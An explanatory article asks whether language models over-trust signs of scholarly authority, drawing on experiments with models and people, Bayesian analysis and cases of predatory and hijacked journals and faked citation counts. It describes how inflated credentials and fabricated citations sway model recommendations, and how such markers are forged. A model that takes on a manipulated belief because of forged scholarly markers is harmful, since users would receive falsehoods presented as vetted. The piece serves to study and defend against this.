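# Do language models over-trust documents that look scholarly?

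## Signs of scholarly authority, and when trusting them is a mistake

Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text after training on very large collections of documents. These collections include research papers, which carry visible signs of scholarly standing, such as reference lists, journal names and citation counts. A marker of authority is any such sign that a document can carry whether or not its claim is true. Readers use these markers as shortcuts when they cannot check a claim themselves. Researchers now test whether language models take the same shortcuts, and whether they are more likely to accept a false claim when it is presented as scholarship.

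The claim that swallowed chewing gum stays in the stomach for seven years is familiar and false. One person might post it on a web forum in a single line. Another might write it up as an abstract, in which "ingested gum base exhibits a mean gastric residence time of seven years", and add three numbered references, a DOI, the name of a gastroenterology journal and a badge with the journal's impact factor. The abstract deserves more confidence than the post only to the extent that documents with these features are right more often than documents without them. When they are, a sensible reader will trust the abstract more, even though its claim is false. But if anyone can add these features in a few minutes, the abstract deserves no extra confidence.

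### What each marker certifies

A reference records an author's assertion that an earlier work bears on the sentence, and a journal may print it without anyone checking the sentence against that work. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies that did check, covering some 32,000 quotations in medical writing. It estimates that 16.9% of quotations misreport their source and that 8.0% do so seriously, usually because the source does not support the claim at all. One early audit found authors asserting that immediate memory span survives in Korsakoff's syndrome and citing works that never mention the syndrome. The error rate has not improved since the 1980s. Still, about five quotations in six are accurate, so a reference to a real work is some evidence for a claim, unlike a fabricated citation, which points to a work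 that does not exist.

Registering an identifier for a document is a clerical act. A DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent link to a document's record. Crossref, a non-profit whose roughly 23,000 member organisations register their own documents, runs the largest registry of scholarly DOIs. In *Beyond the DOI to richer metadata*, a post on Crossref's blog, Ondis (2016) called the DOI "a tool, not a badge of honor". Ondis wrote that having one signals that the owner wants formal citation and thinks the content worth keeping available. Korzec's *Scholarly records in Crossref* also says that a DOI does not imply endorsement or validation, but adds that the record behind it, with its funders and affiliations, can help a reader judge the document. A string that merely looks like a DOI carries even less information. Crossref's *How do I spot a fake "DOI"?* (2025) describes printed DOIs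 that nobody has registered, and registered ones that now lead to an error page or a gambling site.

Journals have their own code, the ISSN. The German National Library states that the issuing office checks only whether a publication meets the formal definition of a serial, not its content or quality. Authors can have an ORCID iD, which anyone can register for with a given name, an email address and a password. ORCID, the non-profit that runs the registry, will not correct factual errors in entries, but it does show who added each one. In webinar slides, ORCID (2022) uses the term "trust markers" only for entries added by a university, publisher or funder, not for those added by the researcher.

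A journal's name tells the reader which editors accepted the paper, and is worth as much as those editors' checks. Ranking badges put a number on the journal or the author. The best known is the impact factor, which the data company Clarivate publishes every year:

impact factor for 2025 = (citations in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023–24) ÷ (articles and reviews it published in 2023–24)

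Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) gives the example of a journal with 4,806 such citations and 1,015 articles and reviews, a ratio of 4.7. A journal's quartile is based on its rank in its subject divided by the number of journals in that subject. A result below 0.25 puts the journal in Q1, so the second journal out of ten qualifies and the third does not. Hirsch proposed the h-index for individuals in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*. An author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.

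These metrics all count citations, and none of them measures the individual paper. Clarivate warns on its *Journal Citation Reports* page that the impact factor is not a measure of any specific paper. It also says that, after a series of policy changes extended the impact factor to all disciplines, having one of any value should indicate that a journal is trustworthy. That helps only readers who look the journal up, because some journals advertise an impact factor they do not have. There is also modest evidence that journals with higher impact factors are more careful. Baethge and Jergas found somewhat fewer quotation errors in them, with a rank correlation of −0.25.

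Author credentials, such as a degree or a university post, show that an institution once examined or hired the person. They are evidence of competence in a field, and only indirectly of whether a claim is true. No institution certifies technical style, but long words, hedged sentences and statistical notation used to be some evidence because they took training and effort to produce.

### How a document reaches a model

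A document can influence a model in two ways. One is training, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers so that it better predicts the next word in a text. The model doesn't normally keep a copy of the text to consult later, only the text's effect on those numbers. If signs of scholarly authority matter in training, they do so by changing how strongly the model learns a claim.

The other route is the context, the text a model receives when it answers, which includes the user's question, any files the user pastes in, and often search results. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the context, and the model writes an answer from them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) explain in *Whose Facts Win?* that models relying only on what they learned in training often invent facts, and that fetched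 evidence reduces such errors. But retrieval also brings in documents that contradict one another, and the model then has to settle on one. Markers can therefore affect both which documents the system selects and which of them the model believes.

A model that only reads its context cannot tell whether a DOI is registered. An agent with web access can follow the link and compare the record with the document, and a matching record is much harder to fake than a printed DOI.

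### How much trust a marker deserves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the exact amount. It is simplest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A confidence of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 75% is odds of 3 to 1. For a marker, the rule reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(marker | true) / P(marker | false)

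The prior odds are the reader's odds before noticing the marker, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The last term, the likelihood ratio, is how often documents with true claims carry the marker divided by how often documents with false claims do.

Suppose a reader is 50% confident that a document's claim is true before checking for scholarly markers, which appear on 60% of documents making true claims and 20% of documents making false ones. Markers are three times as common on true documents, so finding them moves the odds from 1:1 to 3:1 and should raise the reader's confidence to 75%. Now suppose forgers add markers to half of the false documents that lacked them. That adds 40 percentage points, so 60% of false documents carry markers, the same share as true ones. Finding markers should then leave the reader's confidence at 50%.

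| | True documents with markers | False documents with markers | Ratio | Justified confidence if marked | Justified confidence if unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the forgery | 600 | 200 | 3 | 75% | 33% |
| After the forgery | 600 | 600 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

A reader over-trusts a marker when it raises their confidence by more than this ratio justifies. A reader who is still 75% confident in a marked document after the forgery over-trusts it by 25 points, even though the same habit was correct a year earlier. Ignoring markers can also be a mistake. Before the forgery, a reader who stayed at 50% for every document would have trusted marked documents 25 points too little and unmarked ones 17 points too much.

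A marker is not enough to make an implausible claim likely. A reader who gives the chewing-gum story a 5% chance should raise that only to about 14% after seeing a marker with a ratio of 3. Markers that always appear together should also not be counted separately. If a DOI and a journal badge each had a ratio of 3 and appeared independently, their ratios would multiply to 9, which would justify raising a 50% chance to 90%. But if everyone who obtains one also obtains the other, the pair is no more informative than either alone and justifies only 75%.

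Something like the forgers' effect has already happened to technical style, though nobody had to intend it. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, papers posted before peer review, from three archives. They scored the complexity of the prose by sentence length and syllables per word, and checked which of the papers posted since 2023 had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI assistance, but a worse chance among papers with them. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Publication is only a proxy for quality, and a weaker one for truth, and scientists who rely on AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways. But for a reader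 who cannot tell the two groups apart, complex prose becomes weaker evidence of quality as the AI-assisted share grows.

We can't assume that models do this arithmetic. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave language models evidence that varied in informativeness and reliability. They measured the models' confidence by asking for it, by reading the probabilities of their answers, and by sampling repeated answers. The models raised their confidence much as Bayesian theory requires when the evidence was true, but broke its rules with other kinds of evidence. High confidence after strong evidence did not always come with high accuracy.

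### Sensitivity, deference and over-trust

Readers often confuse three findings from studies of markers: sensitivity, deference and over-trust. A model is sensitive to a marker if its answer changes when the marker changes. It defers to the marker if its answer moves toward the marked claim or document. It over-trusts the marker if its answer moves further in that direction than the likelihood ratio justifies. Each finding requires a stricter experiment than the previous one.

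To show that a model is sensitive to scholarly markers, an experimenter must change only the markers and keep the content identical. The two versions of the chewing-gum claim would fail this test because only the abstract reports a measurement, which is itself evidence. The order of the documents and the wording of the question must also stay the same. Many models' answers are partly random, so the experimenter also needs to know how often the answer changes for the same input.

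Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, kept titles, abstracts and order fixed while altering journal names, citation counts, h-indices and affiliations. They tested eight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B, DeepSeek-R1 8B, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they swapped these details between high- and low-standing papers, the models changed 39.2% of their recommendations, a share known as the flip rate. When they instead gave middling papers inflated credentials, the flip rate was 21.7%. Jinadu and colleagues caution that a high flip rate alone does not establish which way the models moved, so they separately counted how many of the changed picks went to a paper of higher standing and tested that share against 50%.

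Measuring deference requires a comparison with no marker of authority, and competing claims that are equally plausible. Schuster and colleagues tested 13 openly downloadable models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They wrote pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, so that nothing learned in training could favour one side, and attributed the facts to invented newspapers, agencies and individuals. They presented each pair in both orders because models tend to favour an option for its position. They then calculated source preference, which is the probability that the model gives an answer when the sources are named minus the probability when they are not. For example, if an answer's probability rises from 50% to 65% when it is attributed to a government agency and its rival to a social media user, the preference is 15 percentage points.

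A citation can also make a model less likely to accept a claim. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) paired both true and false claims with both real and fabricated citations and compared each case with the bare claim. A model that defers to citations would accept more cited claims, whether true or false, so its errors should rise on false claims and fall on true ones. With fabricated citations, Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini instead made fewer errors on false claims and more on true ones, as one would expect if the citations made them suspicious. Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 4 31B and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both, which neither deference nor suspicion explains. DeepSeek V3.2's errors on false claims hardly changed.

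Showing over-trust requires an outside measure of how much trust the marker deserves, and none of these designs has one. An invented government agency has no track record, so no one can say whether a 15-point preference for it is too large or too small. It is also not a mistake for a model to favour highly cited papers when the user has asked for them.

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), by Ashkinaze and colleagues, tests models' trust in news outlets. Its benchmark, as *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes it, pairs altered answers with real outlets whose reliability outside raters have scored. The models' shifts in belief had almost no correlation with those scores (0.089). Their own ratings of the outlets were moderately accurate (0.41), and their shifts correlated better with their own ratings (0.46) than with the outside ones. The models therefore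 both misjudged sources and failed to act fully on their own judgements. This result shows misplaced trust more clearly than excessive trust, since the correlations measure how well a model ranks sources, not whether its beliefs shift too far. The set-up also resembles hearsay, because a user asserts that an outlet said something, and some reluctance to believe the user would be reasonable.

The alternative is to build the track record into the experiment. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* gives fictional informants a controlled record of accuracy, which the model reads before it weighs their testimony. An experimenter who also fixes the prior can then calculate the justified confidence with Bayes' rule and compare it with the model's. The method does not carry over directly to a DOI or a journal badge. To find the likelihood ratio for those markers, someone has to count how many true and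 false documents carry them in the collection the model reads.

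## How people judge credibility from surface signs

Psychologists have been measuring the effect of a source's name for more than seventy years. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave history students at Yale four short articles on current issues, such as whether antihistamines should stay on sale without a prescription. Each article carried one of two source names. Some students read that the antihistamine article came from the New England Journal of Biology and Medicine, which 95% of the class had called trustworthy five days earlier. Others read that it came from a mass-market picture magazine, which 6% had called trustworthy.

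Across the four topics, a net 23.0% of readers moved toward an article's position when it carried the trusted name, and 6.6% when it carried the distrusted one. Both groups answered about the same share of factual questions correctly (84% and 82%), so the name changed what the students accepted but had little effect on what they learned. The effect on opinion varied widely by topic. On whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, a net 36% of readers moved toward the article's position when it was attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and none when it was attributed to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. The medical journal had a much smaller advantage over the magazine, with a net 7 readers out of 31 moving toward the article's position, compared with 4 out of 30. Four weeks later the trusted names had lost their advantage. Hovland and Weiss attributed this to students still remembering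 the content but no longer connecting it with its source.

### When readers fall back on cues

Psychologists later tried to explain why an author's name matters a great deal to some readers and hardly at all to others. The elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980, describes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, readers weigh the arguments, while on the peripheral route they rely on cues that take little effort to use, such as the author's expertise.

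In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) gave undergraduates either strong or weak arguments for requiring students to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. The arguments were attributed to either a national commission on higher education or a class at a local high school. The requirement would start either the next year or in ten years. Students who expected to take the exam themselves responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who would have graduated by then responded mainly to who had written them.

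Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model has a similar division, but in it a cue triggers a rule of thumb that readers have learned from experience, such as "experts are usually right". In one experiment, Chaiken (1980) found that readers who cared about the issue changed their opinions more when they received more arguments, whether or not they liked the communicator. Readers with little at stake changed their opinions more when they liked the communicator, however many arguments they received. In Chaiken's theory, readers can use both processes at once, and they stop evaluating when they feel confident enough for their purpose. Someone may therefore follow a paper's argument closely and still trust it a little more because of the journal it appeared in.

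Both theories predict that readers will rely on cues when they lack the motivation or ability to weigh the content. Ability depends partly on knowledge. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, found that people who could recall little about an issue were more likely to adopt a message's position, apparently because they relied more on external cues. *The Impact of Expert Witness Knowledge on Perceived Credibility*, a paper on how jurors assess experts, lists jargon and the lack of a personal stake among the conditions that favour the peripheral route. A casual reader faces all of these conditions when reading an abstract from an unfamiliar field.

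In *The MAIN Model*, Sundar (2008) extended this reasoning to digital media. MAIN stands for modality (text, sound or video), agency (who or what appears to be the source), interactivity and navigability. Sundar argued that each of these interface features carries cues separate from the content. A count of "likes" suggests that many people endorse an article, and a list of stories chosen by an algorithm can look free of human bias. On this account, a clickable reference number is also a cue because it shows readers that they could check the claim, which may reassure them even if they never check it.

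### Adding empty science to a text

A journal's name can be real evidence, so readers may be right to respond to it. Some experimenters have instead added scientific content that contributes nothing to the text. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings, such as the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. The bad one, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, only restated the finding. Some versions of each added that brain scans link the effect to "frontal lobe brain circuitry", which explains nothing further.

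Adding neuroscience to bad explanations raised their ratings among 81 novices and 22 students in a neuroscience class, but not among 48 experts, according to the summary in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024). The experts even rated good explanations lower when they included neuroscience.

Other researchers have replicated the basic effect many times. Väth and colleagues cite Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 people, which found a mild but highly significant effect among laypeople. Their own preregistered online study of 430 people again found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. Unlike Weisberg's team, they found no sign that it helped bad explanations more than good ones.

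The result also depended heavily on which finding people read about. Väth and colleagues had used the curse of knowledge as an example in a classroom experiment with 887 biology and biochemistry students. The good explanation scored 0.83 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it, on a scale from −2 to 2. An experimenter who tested only that example would have concluded that adding neuroscience lowers readers' ratings of an explanation.

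Brain images have added less credibility than written neuroscience has. McCabe and Castel reported in 2008 that a brain image made the accompanying text more credible. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people, combined the results with the original data, and found little or no effect. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, tested text and images in a series of experiments with 385 students. Superfluous neuroscience text improved the students' ratings of explanations, and adding a brain image made no further difference.

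Readers' existing beliefs also affect whether they accept neuroscience. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, had people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. Participants judged the study sound when its result agreed with their beliefs and criticised the identical study when it did not. Some of this is reasonable, since a surprising result is more likely to be wrong. But it means that experiments on unfamiliar subjects may overstate how much scientific decoration matters when people have already made up their minds.

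Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tried a similar manipulation on people used to reading research. Two hundred Americans with postgraduate degrees, mostly master's, each rated two abstracts from well-cited papers, one about food-sharing among foragers and the other about the job prospects of people with criminal records. Eriksson added a sentence to one abstract, chosen at random, that announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation's symbols didn't correspond to anything in either abstract.

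On a scale from 0 to 100, the abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average. The advantage was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, and 13.9 among those from other fields such as education. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology gave it no advantage (−1.3 points). The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. This result has much less support than the neuroscience one because it comes from a single experiment with one equation and two abstracts.

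*Misplaced trust* (O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin, 2021) tested whether citing scientists makes false stories more believable. In the first two experiments, participants read a made-up story about a government laboratory creating the "Valza Virus" and covering it up. In the third, they read that genetically modified food causes tumours. One version of each story cited scientists and their studies, and the other attributed the same claims to activists. Participants then rated how believable the story was from 1 to 5 and answered questions about their trust in science. The table gives the estimated ratings for people one standard deviation above and below average in that trust.

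| Experiment | High trust, scientists cited | High trust, activists cited | Low trust, scientists cited | Low trust, activists cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: virus, 532 people | 3.77 | 2.90 | 3.82 | 3.90 |
| 2: virus, 472 people | 3.48 | 2.83 | 3.55 | 3.32 |
| 3: modified food, 605 people | 3.59 | 2.98 | 3.96 | 3.77 |

Across the paper's four experiments, people believed the version citing scientists 0.43 standard deviations more than the version citing activists. Most of the effect came from people who trust science, who believed the scientists' version almost as much as other people did but the activists' version much less. The effect held in new samples and on a second topic, though the same team ran every experiment. Because every version cited a source, the experiments can't show whether citing scientists raised belief or citing activists lowered it.

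People who knew more about research methods believed the stories less overall, but their knowledge did not reliably protect them. One version of the food story described a real mouse study that a peer-reviewed journal had published and later retracted. With that version, citing the science had a larger effect on people who knew more about methods. They had learned to look for published experimental data, and the story included it but left out the retraction.

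In the fourth experiment, O'Brien and colleagues asked some people to list three occasions when someone needed to think for themselves instead of trusting a source. Their average belief in the food story was 3.23, compared with 3.54 for people who had listed interesting landscapes. The difference was about the same whether or not the story cited scientists. Because every story in these experiments was false, the result does not show whether the exercise made people better at telling true from false or just more doubtful of everything.

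### Citations under a chatbot's answers

Chatbot citations offer a way to test Sundar's idea that readers respond to the appearance of a source. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2024 experiment in which 303 people each typed ten questions of their own into a website. The site passed the questions to GPT-4 and cut the answers to three sentences. Each participant saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. The citations were bracketed numbers, and participants could see the web address for a number only by moving the mouse over it. For some participants, these addresses came from a Google search on the answer. For others, they were picked at random from the addresses found for earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

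Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The first citation added about 0.4 points, and four more made no significant difference. The effect is small compared with the spread of the ratings, whose standard deviation was above 2. It is also less certain than the reported p-value (below 0.001) suggests, because the analysis treats 3,040 ratings as independent even though each person gave about ten.

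Ding and colleagues write in their abstract that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their evidence for this is indirect. In their statistical model, citations added 0.39 points to trust and making them random subtracted 0.27. That leaves random citations 0.13 points ahead of none, but they did not test whether this difference was distinguishable from zero. The only direct comparison covers random citations that participants had checked. Those answers had an average trust rating of 7.55, no higher than answers without citations.

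The lower ratings for answers with random citations are puzzling, because participants could discover that a citation was irrelevant only by moving the mouse over it, and they did so for just 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. The lower ratings may reflect a chance difference between the 87 people who received random citations and the 110 who received relevant ones. There is firmer evidence that participants gave higher ratings to answers with citations, even though they rarely looked at where the citations led.

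Participants also gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues explain this by saying that people check when they are already doubtful, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's view that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. A disappointing source could also lower trust directly. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because participants chose when to check. In a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, people who opened a source then adopted 58% of answers when the source matched and 16% when it did not. This suggests that reading the source matters, but the pilot had only six participants.

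### Leaving the page to check it

Wineburg and McGrew (2019), in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, observed ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates as they evaluated live websites. In one task, participants compared the sites of two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body for children's doctors in the United States. The American College of Pediatricians is a small group that broke away from it in 2002, after the Academy supported adoption by same-sex couples. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable. The historians were divided, and most of the students preferred the College's.

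The historians and students tended to stay on a site and study its text, logo and domain name. The fact-checkers glanced at it, then opened new browser tabs to find out what others said about the organisation, a habit Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. They reached better conclusions in far less time. Although the groups were small and differed in more than their reading habits, the result is a reason not to treat careful reading as the cure for reliance on cues. Historians examine documents closely for a living, but the organisation they were judging controlled everything they could see on its site.

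Lateral reading is also a shortcut, because the fact-checkers did not evaluate the medical research behind either site. They relied instead on cues from other people, which are harder to fake than cues the publisher controls.

People need shortcuts like these because nobody can check everything. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for all of it alone. A patient reading about a treatment knows far less than any of them. Someone who believed only what they had personally verified could not believe most of science.

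Deference to experts is also usually right, and the experiments on false stories support this more than the title *Misplaced trust* suggests. In all six comparisons in the table, people with high trust in science believed the false story less than people with low trust did. Warren noted this benefit in the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*. Outside the laboratory, a reader who prefers university scientists to activists on the origin of a virus will be right more often than not. O'Brien and colleagues invented a case in which deferring to scientists fails. To show over-trust in the Bayesian sense, they would also have needed to measure how often it succeeds. Rating an abstract higher because it contains Eriksson's equation is a clearer mistake, since anyone who understood the equation would have rated the abstract lower.

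### What this predicts for language models

People who judge credibility from surface signs wrote much of the text that language models learn from. They cite journals to settle arguments, and after a phrase such as "a randomised trial found" they usually write as though the finding were true. A model that predicts such text well should learn to continue in the same way.

Under the two-route theories, markers should matter most when a model knows little about a claim, such as an invented fact or a discovery made after its training, and least when it already knows the answer. If models resemble people, the average effect should also be modest, and smaller in models that know the subject better.

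Developers commonly train models further on people's ratings of the models' answers. If those raters favour cited answers, as Ding's participants did, this training will reward a model for supplying citations. It wouldn't necessarily teach the model to believe documents that contain citations.

The analogy between people and language models could fail. Both theories explain reliance on cues partly as a way to save effort, and people skim when a subject doesn't affect them. A model processes every word in its context whether or not anything is at stake, so only the theories' claims about knowledge carry over easily. Where a model has good knowledge of a subject, it may behave more like Weisberg's neuroscientists, who gave good explanations lower ratings when irrelevant material was added.

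Text is also a poor record of what impresses people. Eriksson's participants did not write that an equation had impressed them, and many were probably unaware that it had. But people do write many warnings about invented references and worthless journals. A model could learn from these to treat such sources as less credible, and some of the models that Khurana and colleagues tested did become less likely to accept claims with fabricated citations.

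Shortcuts are less justified for an agent with web access than for a person, because the agent can check a document with much less time and effort. It can look up dozens of references in a few minutes and search for what others have written about the journal, as the fact-checkers did, if its developers have trained it to do so or the user asks.

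## How worthless papers acquire the marks of real ones

A marker stops being evidence of quality once worthless papers have it as often as sound ones, and forgers can get all the common markers. They can buy peer-reviewed status, copy a journal's title, make up an impact factor, and register a DOI through the same free services that honest researchers use. A quick search exposes many of these forgeries, but some have entered the databases that a careful reader would check.

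### Peer review for a fee

A predatory journal charges authors and claims to be peer reviewed but does little or no review. Its articles can reach people who have no reason to suspect them. *Predatory journals* (Grudniewicz, Moher and Cobey, 2019) describes a woman with breast cancer whose alternative-medicine practitioner gave her an article about vitamin infusions. The article gave them both hope until her son-in-law recognised the journal as predatory.

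To test how easily a bad paper could get accepted, the journalist John Bohannon wrote a cancer paper with deliberate, serious scientific flaws. He sent it under invented names to 304 open-access journals, which are free to read and often charge authors instead. When *Science* published the results in October 2013, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it, an acceptance rate of 62% among those that had decided. Another 29 journals seemed to be abandoned, and 20 were still considering the paper.

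Bohannon's test showed that acceptance by a journal in his sample was poor evidence that an expert had read the paper. He sent nothing to traditional subscription journals, so the test can't show that open-access journals were any worse. In Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013), he agreed that this lack of a control group was a limitation.

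Sorokowski, Kulczycki and colleagues (2017) compared different types of journal in *Predatory journals recruit fake editor*. In 2015 they invented a scientist called Anna O. Szust (*oszust* is Polish for "a fraud") and applied on her behalf to be an editor. Her CV listed no journal articles or reviewing experience, and the books and chapters it did list were made up, as were their publishers.

The team sent the application to 120 journals from each of three lists. The first was Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports*, whose journals have an official impact factor. The second was the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), which admits journals that meet certain standards. The third was a list of suspected predatory journals kept by Jeffrey Beall, a librarian at the University of Colorado.

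| Source of the journals | Made Szust an editor | Replied without an offer | Did not reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beall's list | 40 | 15 | 65 |
| DOAJ | 8 | 45 | 67 |
| *Journal Citation Reports* | 0 | 48 | 72 |

Some journals accepted Szust within hours, four immediately made her editor-in-chief, and none contacted her university. At least a dozen asked for or strongly encouraged a payment. One offered her 40% of the profits from a conference whose speakers would pay to publish.

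The zero in the last row suggests that in 2015 an official impact factor was real evidence that a journal vetted its editors, which also made it worth faking. Some journals with official impact factors might still appoint frauds. If 2% of them would have accepted Szust, a sample of 120 would still contain no acceptances about 9% of the time.

### The case against OMICS

In August 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, sued OMICS, a publisher based in Hyderabad, India. *Federal Trade Commission v. OMICS Group Inc. et al* (2019), the ruling by the US District Court for the District of Nevada, describes how OMICS advertised more than 700 peer-reviewed journals and some 50,000 expert editors and reviewers. During the case OMICS could name only 14,598 editors, and had evidence that 380 of them had agreed to serve. The FTC reported that 49% of the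 69,000 articles OMICS had published showed signs of some form of review.

Several of the editors said they had never received a manuscript. A Canadian journalist wrote an article in ungrammatical sentences and invented words, and an OMICS journal published it without edits. Other OMICS journals accepted two of Bohannon's flawed papers with no substantive comments.

OMICS also advertised high impact factors, although none of its journals had an official one. It had calculated its own from citations it found on Google Scholar, a free search engine for academic writing. Some of its web pages attributed the numbers to *Journal Citation Reports*, while others called them unofficial, often much further down the page than the advertising. Some publishers buy invented impact factors from companies that sell them.

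The websites displayed the logos of PubMed and Medline, the medical databases of the US National Library of Medicine, but the library had refused to index the journals and had asked OMICS to stop claiming a connection. Anyone could have searched Medline and found that the journals weren't there.

In autumn 2017 the court temporarily ordered OMICS to stop its deceptive practices. The judge ruled for the FTC without a trial in March 2019, having found no genuine dispute about the facts that mattered. According to the FTC, the final order requires the defendants to pay $50.1 million and bans false claims about editors, peer review, indexing and citations. BioSpace's *$50 Million Judgment Against Omics Underlines Problem With Predatory Scientific Publishers* notes that a US court may struggle to collect from a company based in India.

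### The trouble with blacklists

An obvious remedy is to publish a list of predatory journals, but even specialists have found it hard to agree on what belongs there. In April 2019, 43 people from ten countries, including researchers, publishers, funders, librarians and patients, met in Ottawa to agree on a definition. It took them 12 hours of discussion and several rounds of surveys and revisions. As Grudniewicz and colleagues report, they defined predatory journals and publishers as "entities that prioritize self-interest at the expense of scholarship". The definition adds four typical signs:

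- false or misleading information, such as a fake impact factor
- departures from good editorial and publishing practice
- a lack of transparency
- aggressive and indiscriminate requests for papers

The group left out the quality of peer review, although many people think of negligent review when they call a journal predatory. Outsiders cannot assess the quality of review, since many honest journals also keep their reviews private. The group also left out intent to deceive, because intent is hard to establish and a journal short of money can look much like a dishonest one.

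Beall ran his list on his own judgement from about 2008 until he took it down in January 2017. By the end of 2016 it covered around 10,000 journals. When some academics called for a replacement, Neylon (2017) opposed any such list in *Blacklists are technically infeasible, practically unreliable and unethical. Period*, arguing that blacklists are always incomplete, invite lawsuits and depend on the biases of whoever compiles them.

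Critics also accused Beall of bias against open access and against journals in developing countries. *After Beall's 'List of predatory publishers'* describes a middle group between the frauds and the well-run journals. Some of these journals have too little money or no community of reviewers, and others publish in English as a second language. A blacklist that treats them as frauds harms the people who write for them. A post in the Library Publishing Coalition's *Predatory publishing global south perspective* argues that the "predatory" label has greatly harmed researchers. It cites a warning that Beall's criteria can still affect promotion and tenure, especially in new fields that rely on open-access journals.

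The Szust experiment partly supports both sides. Journals on Beall's list were five times as likely as those in the DOAJ to appoint her, so being on the list was evidence against a journal. Yet two-thirds of the listed journals did not appoint her, and some sent her papers to review, as an honest journal might. Many of the 65 that never replied may have missed the e-mail, so their silence doesn't prove they were honest.

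Lists of approved journals also contain mistakes. Six of the eight DOAJ journals that accepted Szust were still in the directory in March 2017. Grudniewicz and colleagues also found that some journals appear both on lists of suspected predatory journals and on lists of legitimate ones.

### Copied titles and ISSNs

A forger can also take the identity of a reputable journal. A hijacked journal uses a real journal's title or ISSN as its own. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes a website called the *Journal of Functional Materials* that claims the ISSN 1001-9731. That number belongs to *Functional Materials*, a Chinese journal that the citation database Scopus has indexed since 1993.

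Looking up this ISSN could make a reader trust the fake journal more, because the search leads to an established journal with a nearly identical name. To spot the theft, the reader would have to find the real journal's website and compare the two. Similar names are common enough that Sorokowski and colleagues did not name the journals that had accepted Szust, partly because they feared readers would confuse them with reputable ones.

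### A famous scientist who never existed

Citation counts can also be faked, though this looks harder because they depend on what other authors write. In 2010 Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist at the University of Grenoble, invented a scientist named Ike Antkare and the papers that cited him. *Ike Antkare one of the great stars in the scientific firmament* (Antkare, 2010), the first account of the experiment, lists Antkare as its author. Labbé then published it under his real name in the ISSI Newsletter, which serves researchers who study scientific publishing.

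Labbé used SCIgen, an MIT program that predates modern language models and fills sentence templates with computer-science jargon. Its papers make no sense. In one, the data "proves that four years of hard work were wasted on this project". Labbé generated 100 papers under the name Ike Antkare and had each one cite all 100, including itself. Every paper therefore had 100 citations, enough for an h-index of 100.

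Google Scholar indexed a paper only if it cited at least one work already in the index. Labbé therefore generated one more document that cited real papers and added a reference to it in each of the other 100. He then put all 101 files on a web page and waited for Google to find them.

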